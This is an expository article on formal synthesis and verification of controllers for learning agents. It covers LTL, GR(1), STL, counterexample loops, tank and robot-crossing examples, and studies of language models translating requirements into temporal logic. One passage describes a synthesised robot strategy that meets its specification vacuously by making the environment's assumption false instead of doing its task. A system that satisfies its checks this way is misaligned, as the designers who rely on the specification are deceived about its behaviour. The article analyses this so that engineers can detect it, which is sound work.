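# Synthesising controllers and programs from formal specifications for agents that learn

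## What it means to synthesise an agent from a specification

In computer science, synthesis means automatically generating a controller or program that is guaranteed to meet a formal specification. Engineers normally write, test and repair a program themselves. With synthesis, they write only the specification, and an algorithm either constructs a system that meets it or shows that none exists. The field grew out of mathematical logic in the 1950s, and its classic applications are circuits and communication protocols. Researchers now want the same kind of guarantee for agents that learn, meaning robots, vehicles and software whose behaviour comes partly from training on data. The problem is solved in principle, and increasingly in practice, for one controller and a known finite model, but it remains unsolved for several agents that learn, see different things and change each other's surroundings.

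A specification is a formula or an automaton (a diagram of states and transitions) that defines exactly which behaviours of a system are acceptable. The controller is the part of the system whose actions the synthesis algorithm determines. The environment is everything the controller does not choose, including the weather, customers and other agents. A specification is realizable if some controller can meet it whatever the environment does within the stated assumptions.

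A synthesised program may compute one answer and stop. For example, a synthesis tool can construct code that returns the maximum of x and y from the requirement that the result be at least as large as both and equal to one of them. Most agents are instead reactive systems, which Dimitrova (2025), in *Synthesis of Infinite-State Reactive Systems (Part 1)*, describes as systems that react to inputs in potentially infinite executions. Dimitrova lists circuits, protocols, embedded controllers and operating systems as typical cases.

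### Two small examples

The water level in a tank is a whole number that starts at 2. At each step, a controller reads the level and switches a pump on or off. If the pump is on, it adds one unit. The users of the tank then draw one unit or none. The level must stay between 1 and 3.

At every step, two robots at a crossing each simultaneously choose either 0 to wait or 1 to enter. Only the joint choice (1,1) is unsafe, because then the robots collide. Each robot controls only its own number, so each is part of the other's environment.

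### Verification, synthesis and training

Verification starts from a finished system. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) lists its three inputs as a model of the system, a model of the environment, and the property to check. The output is yes or no, and a "no" typically comes with a counterexample, an execution in which the property fails.

Under the rule "pump on at levels 1 and 2, off at level 3", the tank goes from level 1 to 1 or 2, from level 2 to 2 or 3, and from level 3 to 2 or 3. These six cases prove the rule correct for runs of any length. If an engineer changes the rule to run the pump at level 3 as well, two steps without a draw take the level from 2 to 4, and that run is the counterexample.

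A synthesis algorithm starts without a candidate rule. It receives the model of the tank and the permitted range, treats the problem as a game against the environment, and looks for a strategy that wins against every sequence of draws. Here, any rule that pumps at level 1 and stops at level 3 wins. The algorithm can also prove that no strategy works. If users could draw two units at once, two such draws in a row would take the level from 2 to 0 even with the pump running throughout. The specification would then be unrealizable, and the engineer would learn this before building anything.

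Realizability is a stronger requirement than consistency. Dimitrova illustrates the difference with an arbiter, a circuit that grants two clients access to a shared resource. The specification is that the arbiter never grants both at once and answers every request in the next step. Executions in which the clients never ask at the same time satisfy this specification, but no arbiter can guarantee it, because the clients may ask at the same time. The problem becomes easy if the arbiter may answer at some later point instead. Finkbeiner points out in *Synthesis of Reactive Systems* that a circuit can then ignore the requests and alternate the grants.

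Training works on a score. The usual setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of one agent acting in states whose successors are random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) gives the standard definition as a tuple (S, A, P, R, γ): the states, the actions, the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), a reward R(s, a), and a discount factor γ that is at least 0 and less than 1. A policy π is a rule that maps what the agent has observed to its next action, or to probabilities of actions. The learner seeks a policy with a high expected total

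J(π) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + γ² R(s₂, a₂) + … ].

The tank becomes an MDP once the draws are random. The levels are the states, "on" and "off" are the actions, and the reward could be 1 for every step that ends with the level in range. An optimal policy for this reward would never leave the range. But training returns a policy that scored well on sampled runs. That policy may not be optimal, and the runs may not have included the unlucky sequences of draws. A high score also doesn't rule out behaviour that a specification forbids. With γ = 0.99, an overflow at step 1,000 lowers the score by about one 23,000th as much as the same overflow at the start. And if the designer subtracts the price of electricity from the reward, a policy that sometimes lets the tank run low may outscore one that never does.

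### Requirements about time

"Never overflow" and "let each robot through at some point" are statements about whole sequences of events. The standard language for such statements is linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for reasoning about programs. An LTL formula is true or false of an infinite execution, in which every basic statement ("the pump is on", "robot 1 enters") is true or false at each step. Five operators are enough for what follows.

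| Operator | When it holds at a given step | Example |
|---|---|---|
| X φ, "next" | φ holds at the following step | X enter₁: robot 1 enters at the next step |
| G φ, "always" | φ holds now and at every later step | G (1 ≤ level ≤ 3): the tank stays in range |
| F φ, "eventually" | φ holds now or at some later step | F enter₁: robot 1 gets to enter at some point |
| φ U ψ, "until" | ψ holds now or later, and φ holds at every step before that | wait₂ U enter₁: robot 2 waits until robot 1 enters, and robot 1 does enter |
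| φ W ψ, "weak until" | as for "until", or else φ holds for ever | wait₂ W enter₁: the same, except that robot 1 may never enter |

Read literally, the formula wait₂ U enter₁ lets robot 2 stop waiting at the same step that robot 1 enters, so it does not by itself prevent a collision. Preventing one requires G ¬(enter₁ ∧ enter₂), which means that the robots never both enter at the same step. Operators can also combine. For example, G F enter₁ means that at every step robot 1 still has another entry ahead, or equivalently that it enters infinitely often.

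The formula against collisions is a safety property, which means that any violation can be detected after finitely many steps. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, and no finite observation can refute it. For example, F enter₁ can still come true after robot 1 has waited for a million steps. Adding a deadline makes the requirement a safety property, because a violation of "robot 1 enters within ten steps" can be detected by step ten.

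The crossing needs both safety and liveness requirements, because two robots that wait forever are safe and only the liveness requirement G F enter₁ ∧ G F enter₂ rules them out.

### What "learning-enabled" can mean

*Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "learning-enabled component" for parts whose behaviour comes from training on data, such as neural networks that detect objects, predict trajectories, plan motion or steer. The word "learning" does not specify whether the learning has finished or who is doing it, and the possible guarantees depend on both.

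Often the component is frozen. Engineers train a network to read the tank's gauge from a camera image, stop the training and install the result. The network is then a fixed function, which a verifier can in principle treat like any other code. In practice this is hard. Seshia and colleagues point to the nonlinear parts and the thousands of parameters, and conclude that verification will need new abstraction techniques. Even when the network is frozen, the conditions of use can still differ from the training data. Lindemann and colleagues list this shift as a cause of fragility, along with the difficulty of the optimisation problem and the models' lack of robustness.

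An agent may instead keep learning while it runs. If a pump controller adjusts its policy every night, a proof about Monday's policy does not cover Tuesday's. According to Seshia and colleagues, designers can either account in advance for every change the learner may undergo when they verify it, or verify it again incrementally as it changes.

An agent may also stay unchanged while its neighbours learn. The usual model is a Markov game, an MDP in which several agents choose actions at once. The next state depends on the joint action, and each agent i has its own reward Rᵢ. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the agents' objectives may compete; in the two-player zero-sum case, one agent's gain is the other's loss. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* observes that there is no longer a single best policy, since each agent's best response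 depends on what the others do. At the crossing, a robot trying to get through should enter if the other always waits, and wait if the other always enters.

Suppose robot 1 enters the crossing with probability 0.5 at each step and robot 2, independently, with probability 0.1, so the chance of a collision is 0.05 per step. If robot 2 learns that entering increases its return and raises its probability to 0.8, the chance of a collision rises to 0.4, although neither the crossing nor robot 1's policy has changed. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) states that an agent's expected return can change because others update their policies, even when its own policy and the environment itself stay the same. The convergence guarantees of single-agent reinforcement learning then no longer hold, because they assume a fixed MDP. According to *A Modular Perspective for Modeling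 MARL Systems* (2026), the effect is stronger when agents know less about each other's policies.

Synthesis can handle an unpredictable neighbour by assuming that the environment may do anything. Robot 1 can then guarantee that no collision occurs, but only by waiting for ever, since robot 2 might enter at any step. To get across, robot 1 needs a stronger assumption about robot 2, for instance that it enters only at even steps. If robot 2 is still learning, something has to ensure that this assumption stays true.

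### From Church's problem to Verified AI

The logician Alonzo Church posed the synthesis problem for circuits in 1957. In Finkbeiner's formulation, a specification is a set of acceptable infinite sequences of inputs and outputs. The task is to find a function that computes the next output from the inputs so far, such that every infinite sequence of inputs leads to an acceptable sequence of inputs and outputs. J. Richard Büchi and Lawrence Landweber solved the problem in 1969 by treating it as a game between the system and its environment. Their solution and most later work concern finite-state systems, although *Synthesis of Infinite State Systems* (2025) notes that Church did not explicitly restrict the problem to them.

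Church's problem was solvable but not practical to solve. Its logic is so expressive that no fixed number of nested exponentials bounds the computation needed to translate its formulas into automata, and in 1974 Larry Stockmeyer predicted that every attempt at an efficient algorithm would fail. LTL reduced the computation needed for translation to a double exponential. The search for practical algorithms, which Finkbeiner dates to the mid-2000s, produced tools that could synthesise, among other things, an arbiter for an industrial on-chip bus and a driver for an Intel network controller. In all of this work, the specification and the model of the environment were mathematical objects that somebody had written down in full.

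Verified AI is Seshia and colleagues' name for the goal of building AI-based systems with strong, ideally provable, assurances of correctness against mathematically specified requirements. They first published their programme in 2016 and named five challenges: modelling the environment, writing the specification, modelling systems that learn, building computational engines for training, testing and verification, and designing systems that are correct by construction.

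Seshia and colleagues discuss synthesis as part of the challenge of correct-by-construction design. They cite reactive synthesis from temporal logic as a precedent and ask whether a comparable design process can exist for AI. It would have to cover both the learned parts, including the choice of training data and model structure, and the assembly of learned and conventional parts into one system. They found no theory of such assembly comparable to those for digital circuits and embedded systems.

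The other challenges affect synthesis just as directly. Seshia and colleagues doubt that anyone can list all the variables in the environment of a car in rush-hour traffic. A cautious model of the environment can include more behaviours than are possible, but a verifier using it then reports too many errors that could never occur. In synthesis, such a model can mean that no controller meets the specification, as with the tank whose users may draw two units at once.

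### The unsolved case

Lindemann and colleagues end their survey with a list of open problems. They write there that single learning-enabled agents are by now "fairly well understood", but that it is unclear how to design learning-enabled systems of many agents because of their size, their complex network structure, and the data dependencies between agents.

Size is a problem because ten robots with 100 states each have 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, joint states, which is too many to enumerate. Network structure means who senses, informs or obstructs whom. *A Neurosymbolic Approach for Safe Multi-Agent Systems*, the slides for a research project on this gap, adds that errors in learned components affect the network. For example, if robot 1's camera fails to detect robot 2, the network loses a link that the design relied on.

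Methods such as conformal prediction, which bounds a model's error from a sample of past cases, typically assume that the cases are independent draws from one distribution, or at least that their order carries no information. Records of robots that react to one another may well violate both assumptions, which would undermine these methods. Lindemann and colleagues expect that many-agent systems may also need new specification languages, and they do not know how to distribute the statistical techniques over many agents.

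"Fairly well understood" is a relative judgement, since the same list of open problems includes several that affect even a single agent, such as the gap between simulation and reality and guarantees for operation over long periods. The verdict on multiple agents has held up better. For agents built on large language models, the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) found that most verification work still targets the plans of single agents. It found no general framework for verifying agents separately and combining the results when the agents can be connected in any pattern.

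## Writing the specification and its assumptions

A synthesis algorithm guarantees only that the controller it returns satisfies its specification. If an engineer writes the wrong formula, the controller will provably satisfy that formula but may not do what the engineer intended. Verification has the same weakness. According to *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a checker that uses a wrong formula can miss the violation in an unsafe plan.

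### Choosing the propositions

Logicians call the basic statements in a formula atomic propositions. A labelling function lists the propositions that hold in each state of the model. The crossing needs three propositions besides enter₁ and enter₂: ask₁ (robot 1 is waiting to cross), person (somebody is on the crossing) and odd (the step has an odd number). Robot 1 knows the values of these three before it chooses.

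A formula cannot distinguish between situations that its propositions describe identically. Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026) met this problem in *NeuroSTAR* when they used language models to formalise Virginia's driving code. One section of the code describes several kinds of aggressive driving, including speeding and following too closely. Their library of 352 propositions had one entry for all of them. The resulting formula therefore specified only that the vehicle never drives aggressively, which is not enough for an engineer to derive a test for tailgating.

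*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) recommends that each proposition describe a single state, event or condition in positive form. Some language models in the paper's experiments defined both "connection successful" and "connection unsuccessful". If these are independent variables, both can be true at once. Defining only the first and negating it avoids the problem.

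### Choosing the logic

*Formal Synthesis of Controllers for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Yin, Gao and Yu, 2024) surveys the specification languages in use. The main ones differ in what they describe.

| Language | What it describes | Example at the crossing | What speaks for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTL | infinite sequences of true and false propositions | G F enter₁: robot 1 enters infinitely often | suits systems with no planned end |
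| LTL over finite traces (LTLf) | finite sequences of the same kind | F enter₁: robot 1 enters before the shift ends | suits missions that end, and needs simpler automata |
| Signal temporal logic (STL) | real-valued signals over time | G[0,60] (distance ≥ 2): the robots stay 2 metres apart for 60 seconds | handles physical quantities and deadlines, and gives a margin |
| Probabilistic requirement | the probability that an execution satisfies a formula | P(no collision in ten entries) ≥ 0.99 | tolerates rare failures that no controller can exclude |

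LTL and LTLf have the same syntax, so they are easy to confuse. On a finite trace, G F enter₁ requires F enter₁ to hold even at the last step. Because no step follows it, the formula means only that robot 1 enters at that last step. Saha and colleagues nevertheless chose LTLf for vehicles because the vehicles' missions end.

In STL, each proposition compares a real-valued function of the state with a threshold, and each temporal operator carries a time interval. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, describe its second, numerical reading, the robustness value ρ. For "distance ≥ 2", ρ is the distance minus 2. "And" takes the smaller of two values and "or" the larger. "Always" takes the minimum over the interval and "eventually" the maximum. For the example in the table,

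ρ = min { distance(t) − 2 : 0 ≤ t ≤ 60 }.

If the robots come no closer than 2.3 metres, ρ is 0.3 and the run satisfies the formula. If their closest approach is 1.9 metres, ρ is −0.1 and the run violates it. Unlike a yes-or-no result, ρ shows how close a run came to failing, but because it is a minimum, it reflects only the worst moment. To use it, whoever writes the specification has to choose physical units, thresholds and time scales. *ReasonSTL* (2026) notes that most work on translating English into temporal logic avoids these choices.

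The guarantee also changes with the model. Yin and colleagues require every possible execution to satisfy the formula φ when the environment is unpredictable. If the transitions have known probabilities, the requirement can be P(φ) ≥ 1 − ε for a small ε. Suppose robot 2 enters with probability 0.1 at each step, independently. Robot 1 then avoids a collision with probability 0.9 if it enters once, 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35 if it enters ten times, and 0 if it enters infinitely often. A probabilistic requirement here therefore needs a finite horizon, and the guarantee holds only while the probability of 0.1 is correct.

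### Three requirements, one of them wrong

An engineer translates three English sentences into LTL:

1. "The robots must never enter together": G ¬(enter₁ ∧ enter₂).
2. "Whenever robot 1 asks to cross, it must get to enter": G (ask₁ → F enter₁).
3. "Robot 1 may enter except while a person is on the crossing": G (¬person → enter₁).

Formula 2 needs both temporal operators. Without G, it would cover only a request made at the first step, and without F, robot 1 would have to enter at the same step as its request.

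Formula 3 is wrong. An implication is false only when its left side is true and its right side is false, so a single step in which the crossing is empty and robot 1 waits violates the formula. The English sentence allows that step, since "may enter" does not mean "must enter". When a person is on the crossing, the left side is false, so the formula allows robot 1 to enter, which the English forbids. The correct translation is G (person → ¬enter₁).

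Newcomb and Ochoa found the same mistake with a real requirement that permits a manual override except under two special conditions. Six language models made five attempts each, and about one attempt in six was correct.

*NeuroNL2LTL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) automatically rejects formulas that no run satisfies and formulas that every run satisfies. The faulty formula 3 passes both checks. Comparing two candidates φ and ψ is more informative. An algorithm searches for a run that satisfies one but not the other (φ ∧ ¬ψ or ¬φ ∧ ψ). If no such run exists, the candidates are equivalent. Otherwise, somebody has to judge the run it finds. Saha and colleagues automate this by having language models write several candidates, vote on the runs that separate them, and revise.

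A user who can't read LTL can check a formula once it is translated into English. In *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026) use fixed grammatical rules to turn the formula back into a sentence, then ask the user to confirm it. The faulty formula 3 would come back as "always, if no person is on the crossing, robot 1 enters".

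### How accurately language models translate

Language models rarely get the notation wrong, and most of their errors are in meaning. Newcomb and Ochoa collected 450 formulas for 15 requirements and found two syntax errors. They also found 32 omissions of part of the requirement, 29 badly formulated propositions, 23 cases of logic that could accept a violation, and 18 missing temporal operators. The best model, GPT 5.2, was right on 83% of first attempts. In *Syntax Is Easy, Semantics Is Hard*, Danso, Hasan and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with security requirements, where the most common error was giving a temporal operator the wrong scope. Performance improved substantially when they posed the task as completing a Python program.

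Language models translate English into LTL less accurately as the formulas get more complex. Bayat and colleagues generated 1,475 formulas and described each in English in four ways, which gave 5,900 pairs. Claude Opus 4.7, the best of five models, produced an equivalent formula for 67.7% of the pairs, or 69.0% with examples in the prompt. The size of the formula and of its automaton predicted failure much better than the length of the English sentence. Some of the apparent failures came from the data. Reviewers rewrote 29% of the paraphrases, which raised average success by about ten percentage points.

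Matching words to propositions is a separate difficulty. English, Walker and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation*, using sentences in which "long chair" stands for the proposition about a bench. One fine-tuned system was right on all three datasets when the sentences contained only placeholders, but its accuracy was between 46% and 60% when it also had to identify the propositions. That experiment used older and smaller models, but Opus 4.7 also dropped to 48.4% when Bayat and colleagues replaced the placeholders with regions a robot had to visit.

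Some reported scores are higher, mostly on easier data. Saha and colleagues reached 96.4% and 100% on two datasets after removing ambiguous sentences from them. They also found that 76 of 100 test pairs in another widely used dataset appeared in its training data. The robot instructions in one of these benchmarks average nine words, while the sections of Virginia's driving code average 273. Four language-model generators agreed on the meaning of 87% of the instructions but only 25% of the sections.

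No reference formulas exist for most of the driving code, so reviewers looked at the shortest run that violated each formula and judged whether that run also broke the law. The run broke the law for 89 of 106 sections. This test would have caught the faulty formula 3, but it can miss a formula that forbids too little.

Older models commonly misread a delayed obligation as an immediate one, as if formula 2 had no F. In *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), GPT-4o translated 49 of 112 aerospace requirements correctly. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* found no study with a rate of errors in meaning below 10% for open-ended tasks. The later stages of the pipeline were far more reliable. Bayat and colleagues obtained a controller for 97% of the correctly translated requirements that their software supports, and every controller satisfied its formula.

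### What the controller may assume

Even with formula 3 corrected, no controller for robot 1 can meet all three requirements. A person who never leaves the crossing would keep robot 1 waiting for ever, and robot 2 might enter at any step. The engineer therefore adds assumptions about the environment and asks for a controller that satisfies

assumptions → guarantees.

According to *Automated Synthesis of Controllers for Search and Rescue from Temporal Logic Specifications* (2013), Misra and Chandy introduced this assume-guarantee form in 1981. At the crossing, the assumptions could be

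G (odd → ¬enter₂) ∧ G F (odd ∧ ¬person).

Robot 2 enters only at even steps, and the crossing is free of people at infinitely many odd steps, so Robot 1 can enter at each of those odd steps. The weaker assumption G F ¬person would not be enough, because the crossing might be free of people only at even steps.

Assumptions can also be too strong. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (2008) gives an example in which the environment can send "cancel" constantly and so prevent the controller from ever answering a request. Assuming that nobody ever cancels makes the specification realizable, but the resulting controller ignores the cancel signal. The paper also gives an algorithm for computing less restrictive assumptions.

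### Satisfying the formula by breaking the assumption

The implication fails only when the assumptions hold and the guarantees don't, so a controller can satisfy it by making an assumption false. Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction.

Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, show how a controller can satisfy its specification by making an assumption false. In their example, a robot in a six-cell maze has to keep visiting two opposite corners, and its route leads through the middle, where a second robot may stand in the way. The assumption is that the second robot keeps visiting the other two corners and so eventually clears the middle. The synthesis tool slugs produced a strategy in which the first robot waits for the second to move up, drives into the corner the second has left, and stays there forever. The second robot can't return to that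 corner, so the assumption is false and the strategy is formally correct, even though the first robot doesn't keep visiting its own two corners.

Majumdar and colleagues also require that the environment always have some way to meet its assumptions. LTL cannot express this requirement, because an LTL formula describes single runs and the requirement concerns the alternatives open at each point. They therefore changed the synthesis algorithm, whose worst-case running time still grows with the square of the number of states. *Cooperative Reactive Synthesis* (2015) goes further and favours controllers that help the environment meet its assumptions.

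An engineer can also look for the problem beforehand. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, describe a test that swaps the roles and checks whether the environment can meet the assumptions whatever the controller does. They consider this condition rather strong, and the maze fails it even though a good strategy exists. The debugging method in *Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis* (2014) instead shows the user the positions from which the controller can win only by violating an assumption.

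### When the other agent keeps learning

An assume-guarantee specification also requires nothing of the system once an assumption has failed. Bloem and colleagues imagine an air-traffic controller synthesised for fewer than 100 simultaneous arrivals. When the 101st plane appears, the controller may serve none of them and still satisfy its specification.

A learning neighbour makes such a failure likely. Suppose robot 2 retrains overnight and enters at step 7. Robot 1, relying on the assumption, enters too, and they collide. The implication is then true whatever robot 1 does, even if it collides at every later step.

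Robot 1 may itself have caused the change. Robot 2 earns a reward for each entry without a collision, so it had good reason to avoid odd steps while robot 1 used all of them. If a new controller makes robot 1 enter only on request, most odd steps become free and robot 2 learns to use them. Checking the specification would not reveal this, because neither the formula nor the model includes robot 2's training.

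Assumptions are safer when they rest on something that training can't change. Suppose fixed hardware makes robot 2 signal every entry one step ahead, so that G (¬signal₂ → X ¬enter₂) holds. Then, whatever timetable robot 2 learns, robot 1 can avoid collisions by entering only after a step without a signal. Robot 1's progress still depends on robot 2's policy, since robot 2 may learn to signal at every step.

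The engineer should therefore write separate implications for safety and progress, so that the guarantee against collisions still holds if the progress assumption fails. The corrected formula 3 needs no assumption, because robot 1 can always wait. Bloem and colleagues also describe controllers that tolerate up to k violations of the safety assumptions between sufficiently long violation-free periods. Contracts between agents are instead meant to make the assumption hold.

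### Requirements about what a network recognises

Robot 1 doesn't observe whether the proposition "person" is true, only whether its neural network reports a person. If the engineer replaces "person" with "detected", a robot with a blind camera satisfies G (detected → ¬enter₁) even if it drives into people. The specification also needs to require that the network report a person exactly when the image shows one. Stating this formally would require a definition of "person" in terms of pixels, which Seshia and colleagues consider extremely difficult, if not impossible, to write.

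One proposal is to specify the behaviour of the whole system first and derive from it what the network has to do. For example, robot 1 must stay at least 0.5 metres from anyone standing on the crossing. It drives at 1 metre per second and needs 0.5 metres to stop, so it must brake by the time the person is 1 metre away. If people are visible from 1.5 metres and the camera takes ten images per second, the network has five images in which to detect the person, and the robot still stops in time if the network misses the person in four of them. Testers can measure the distance on a track or in a simulator without defining what a person looks like, and the STL robustness value gives the margin by which the robot kept its distance.

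Engineers can also check a different property of the network, also called "robustness", which requires that small changes to an image not change the answer. For a network f, an image x and a tolerance δ, this means f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ whose pixels each differ from those of x by at most δ. The property is easy to state formally because its definition does not refer to people. However, a network that always reports an empty crossing satisfies it, because the property does not require the answer to be right.

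## Synthesising one controller when the model is known

The classical algorithm turns an LTL formula into a controller in four steps. It translates the formula into an automaton, converts the automaton into a game between the controller and the environment, computes a winning strategy, and writes the strategy as a program or a circuit. Every step is exact, so with enough time and memory the algorithm always determines whether a controller exists.

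### From a formula to a circuit

*SemML 2.0* (Křetínský, Meggendorfer and Prokop, 2026), which describes a current synthesis tool, introduces the problem with the formula G (request ↔ X grant). The environment controls the request signal and the system controls the grant signal. From the second step on, the system must give a grant exactly when there was a request one step earlier.

An automaton that checks a run against this formula only has to store whether the environment made a request in the previous step. If the grant signal doesn't match, the automaton moves to a rejecting state and stays there.

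A rejecting state is not enough for liveness requirements, because no finite run violates them. A parity automaton therefore gives every state a number, called a colour. In Finkbeiner's convention, it accepts an infinite run if the smallest colour that occurs infinitely often is even. For G F enter₁, a state has colour 0 if robot 1 has just entered the crossing and colour 1 otherwise. If robot 1 enters infinitely often, the smallest recurring colour is 0 and the automaton accepts. Otherwise, only colour 1 recurs and the automaton rejects.

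The automaton must also be deterministic: from each state, each combination of signals leads to exactly one next state. Many translations of LTL first produce a nondeterministic automaton, which accepts if at least one of several possible runs succeeds. For F G ¬person ("from some step on, nobody is on the crossing"), such an automaton guesses when the last person has left. This doesn't work in a game, because the environment could wait for the guess and then send another person. Safra's 1988 construction removes the guesses but can turn n states into 2^O(n log n). According to Finkbeiner, Michel proved the construction optimal.

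The system and the environment then play a game on the deterministic automaton. At each step the system picks the output signals, the environment picks the input signals, and the automaton moves to the next state. The system wins if the automaton accepts the resulting infinite run. The order of moves matters because a circuit can grant a request in the same step only if the environment moves first. Robot 1 has to choose without seeing what robot 2 does at that step, so in that game the system moves first.

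A winning strategy for the system needs only finite memory, so an algorithm can return it as a Mealy machine, a finite table that gives the output and the next state for each state and input. For the request example, the table has two states. Many tools then produce a circuit, in which memory cells store the state and logic gates compute the outputs. The example needs only one memory cell, which stores each request and outputs it one step later as the grant.

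### Solving the game for the tank

In the tank game, the controller first chooses whether to add a unit, and the users then choose how much to draw. The requirement is a safety property, so the board consists only of the water levels, and the algorithm can work with sets of levels. It starts with all permitted levels and repeatedly removes those from which the controller cannot be sure of staying in the set:

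W₀ = {1, 2, 3}

Wₖ₊₁ = { s in Wₖ : for some p in {0, 1}, s + p − d is in Wₖ for every possible draw d }

The number p is 1 if the pump is on and 0 if it is off. The table lists the possible next levels for users who can draw up to two units and for users who can draw at most one. A negative number means that the tank cannot meet the demand.

| Level | Pump | Next level, draws of 0, 1 or 2 | Next level, draws of 0 or 1 |
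|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | −1, 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |
| 1 | on | 0, 1 or 2 | 1 or 2 |
| 2 | off | 0, 1 or 2 | 1 or 2 |
| 2 | on | 1, 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 |
| 3 | off | 1, 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 |
| 3 | on | 2, 3 or 4 | 3 or 4 |

Suppose the users can draw two units. At level 1, both pump settings can lead to level 0 or lower, so the algorithm removes level 1 in the first round. It keeps levels 2 and 3, because "on" at level 2 and "off" at level 3 both keep the level between 1 and 3. But both of these choices can lead to level 1, which has now been removed, so the algorithm removes levels 2 and 3 in the second round. The winning set is then empty, so the specification is unrealizable from every starting level.

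The rounds also give the users' winning strategy. At level 3 with the pump on, they draw nothing and the tank overflows. In every other case they draw two units, and the tank falls below level 1 within two steps. An engineer can use this strategy to see what is wrong with the specification.

If the users can draw at most one unit, every level has a safe pump setting, so the algorithm removes nothing and all three levels are winning. The pump must run at level 1, may run or not at level 2, and must be off at level 3. The algorithm always terminates, because each round either removes a level or is the last. A designer can also use its table of permitted actions to build a shield, which blocks a learning agent's unsafe actions.

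The free choice at level 2 can make the program smaller. In binary, levels 1, 2 and 3 are 01, 10 and 11. A controller that pumps only at level 1 can switch the pump on whenever the left bit is 0, which takes one inverter. This rule would also pump at 00, but that level never occurs. A controller that pumps at levels 1 and 2 needs both bits. Křetínský and colleagues make use of both free choices and inputs that never occur. Their game solver returns sets of correct choices, from which their tool looks for a small machine, and their simplified circuits have to be correct only for combinations of signals that can occur.

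### The cost for full LTL

Every algorithm for synthesis from LTL takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. Translating the formula into a nondeterministic automaton can increase its size exponentially, and making that automaton deterministic can add a second exponential increase. If a formula of length n needed exactly 2 to the power 2ⁿ states, a formula of length 5 would need about 4.3 billion. Checking a finished controller against a formula is much easier in principle, since it needs only polynomial memory.

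SemML, by Křetínský and colleagues, avoids building the whole automaton where possible. It adds states on demand and repeatedly tests whether the part built so far is enough to determine who wins the game. A machine-learning model, trained only on synthetic data, guides the exploration by predicting which choices will win. A wrong prediction slows the search but can't produce a wrong controller, because the game solver still has to find a winning strategy.

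The tests used 1,585 problems from the 2025 edition of SYNTCOMP, the annual competition for synthesis tools, and allowed 30 minutes for each. SemML 2.0 produced a Mealy machine for 1,391 problems and a circuit for 1,375. The tool ltlsynt, which had won the competition, produced a Mealy machine for 1,204 and a circuit for 1,213. The worst case is fairly rare in this collection. All the tools solved 924 of the problems in under ten seconds, although none solved the hardest 128.

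Another way to save work is bounded synthesis, which Finkbeiner describes as a search restricted to implementations of a small, fixed size. If the search fails, the user can raise the limit and try again.

### GR(1), a cheaper fragment

Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues (2011), in *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs*, reduce the cost by restricting the formulas. Their fragment is called General Reactivity of rank 1, or GR(1), and its formulas have the form

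(G F p₁ ∧ … ∧ G F pₘ) → (G F q₁ ∧ … ∧ G F qₙ),

where the p's and q's contain no temporal operators. The left side states what the environment does infinitely often, and the right side what the system must then do infinitely often. Initial conditions and rules about single steps, such as the tank's limits, go into the permitted moves of the game.

Suppose the tank must also become full again and again, so that G F (level = 3) holds. Users who draw one unit at every step can keep the level at 2 for ever, and the requirement is unrealizable. The engineer therefore assumes that the users infinitely often draw nothing:

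G F ¬draw → G F (level = 3).

Now the choice at level 2 matters. A controller that always pumps there wins, because the next step without a draw raises the level to 3, while one that never pumps there loses because the level never rises above 2.

Bloem and colleagues solve such games in O(mnN²) symbolic steps, where N is the number of states. Each symbolic step computes all the states that lead into a given set of states. The algorithm skips both slow translations because the user supplies formulas or automata that are already deterministic. N can still be large, since twenty yes-or-no variables give about a million states.

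Many requirements fit the GR(1) form with a little extra memory. For G (ask₁ → F enter₁), the engineer adds one bit that records whether a request is still open and requires the bit to be off infinitely often. GR(1) can't express several independent requirements of the form "if this happens infinitely often, so does that". Bloem and colleagues argue that the fragment is still expressive enough for practical use, citing their specifications for a buffer from IBM and an arbiter of the AMBA bus, written when other researchers had only tackled toy examples such as traffic lights.

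### Syntax-guided synthesis and the counterexample loop

In classical program synthesis, the program computes one answer and stops, and no environment makes moves while it runs. The main difficulty is instead the infinite number of candidate programs.

Syntax-guided synthesis (SyGuS) uses a grammar to narrow the search. *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?* (Egolf, Zhou and Tripakis, 2026) defines the task as finding a program that the grammar can generate and that satisfies the specification. Many tools use a counterexample loop, in which one part proposes a candidate program and a checker either proves it correct or returns an input on which it fails. The next candidate must be correct on all the inputs collected so far.

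The pump rule for users who draw at most one unit is small enough to find this way. The grammar allows rules of the form "on if level ≤ c, otherwise off", with c from 0 to 3. The specification requires 1 ≤ level + pump − draw ≤ 3 for every level from 1 to 3 and every draw of 0 or 1.

| Candidate | Result of the check |
|---|---|
| c = 3, always on | fails at level 3 without a draw, where the next level is 4 |
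| c = 0, always off | fails at level 1 with a draw of one unit, where the next level is 0 |
| c = 1, on at level 1 only | holds in all six cases |

The first counterexample excludes every rule that pumps at level 3, and the second excludes every rule that stops at level 1. This saves much checking in larger grammars, but the search can still be long. In the experiments of Egolf and colleagues, Cataclyst, a tool for synthesising recursive functions, tried an average of about 500 candidates per problem solved.

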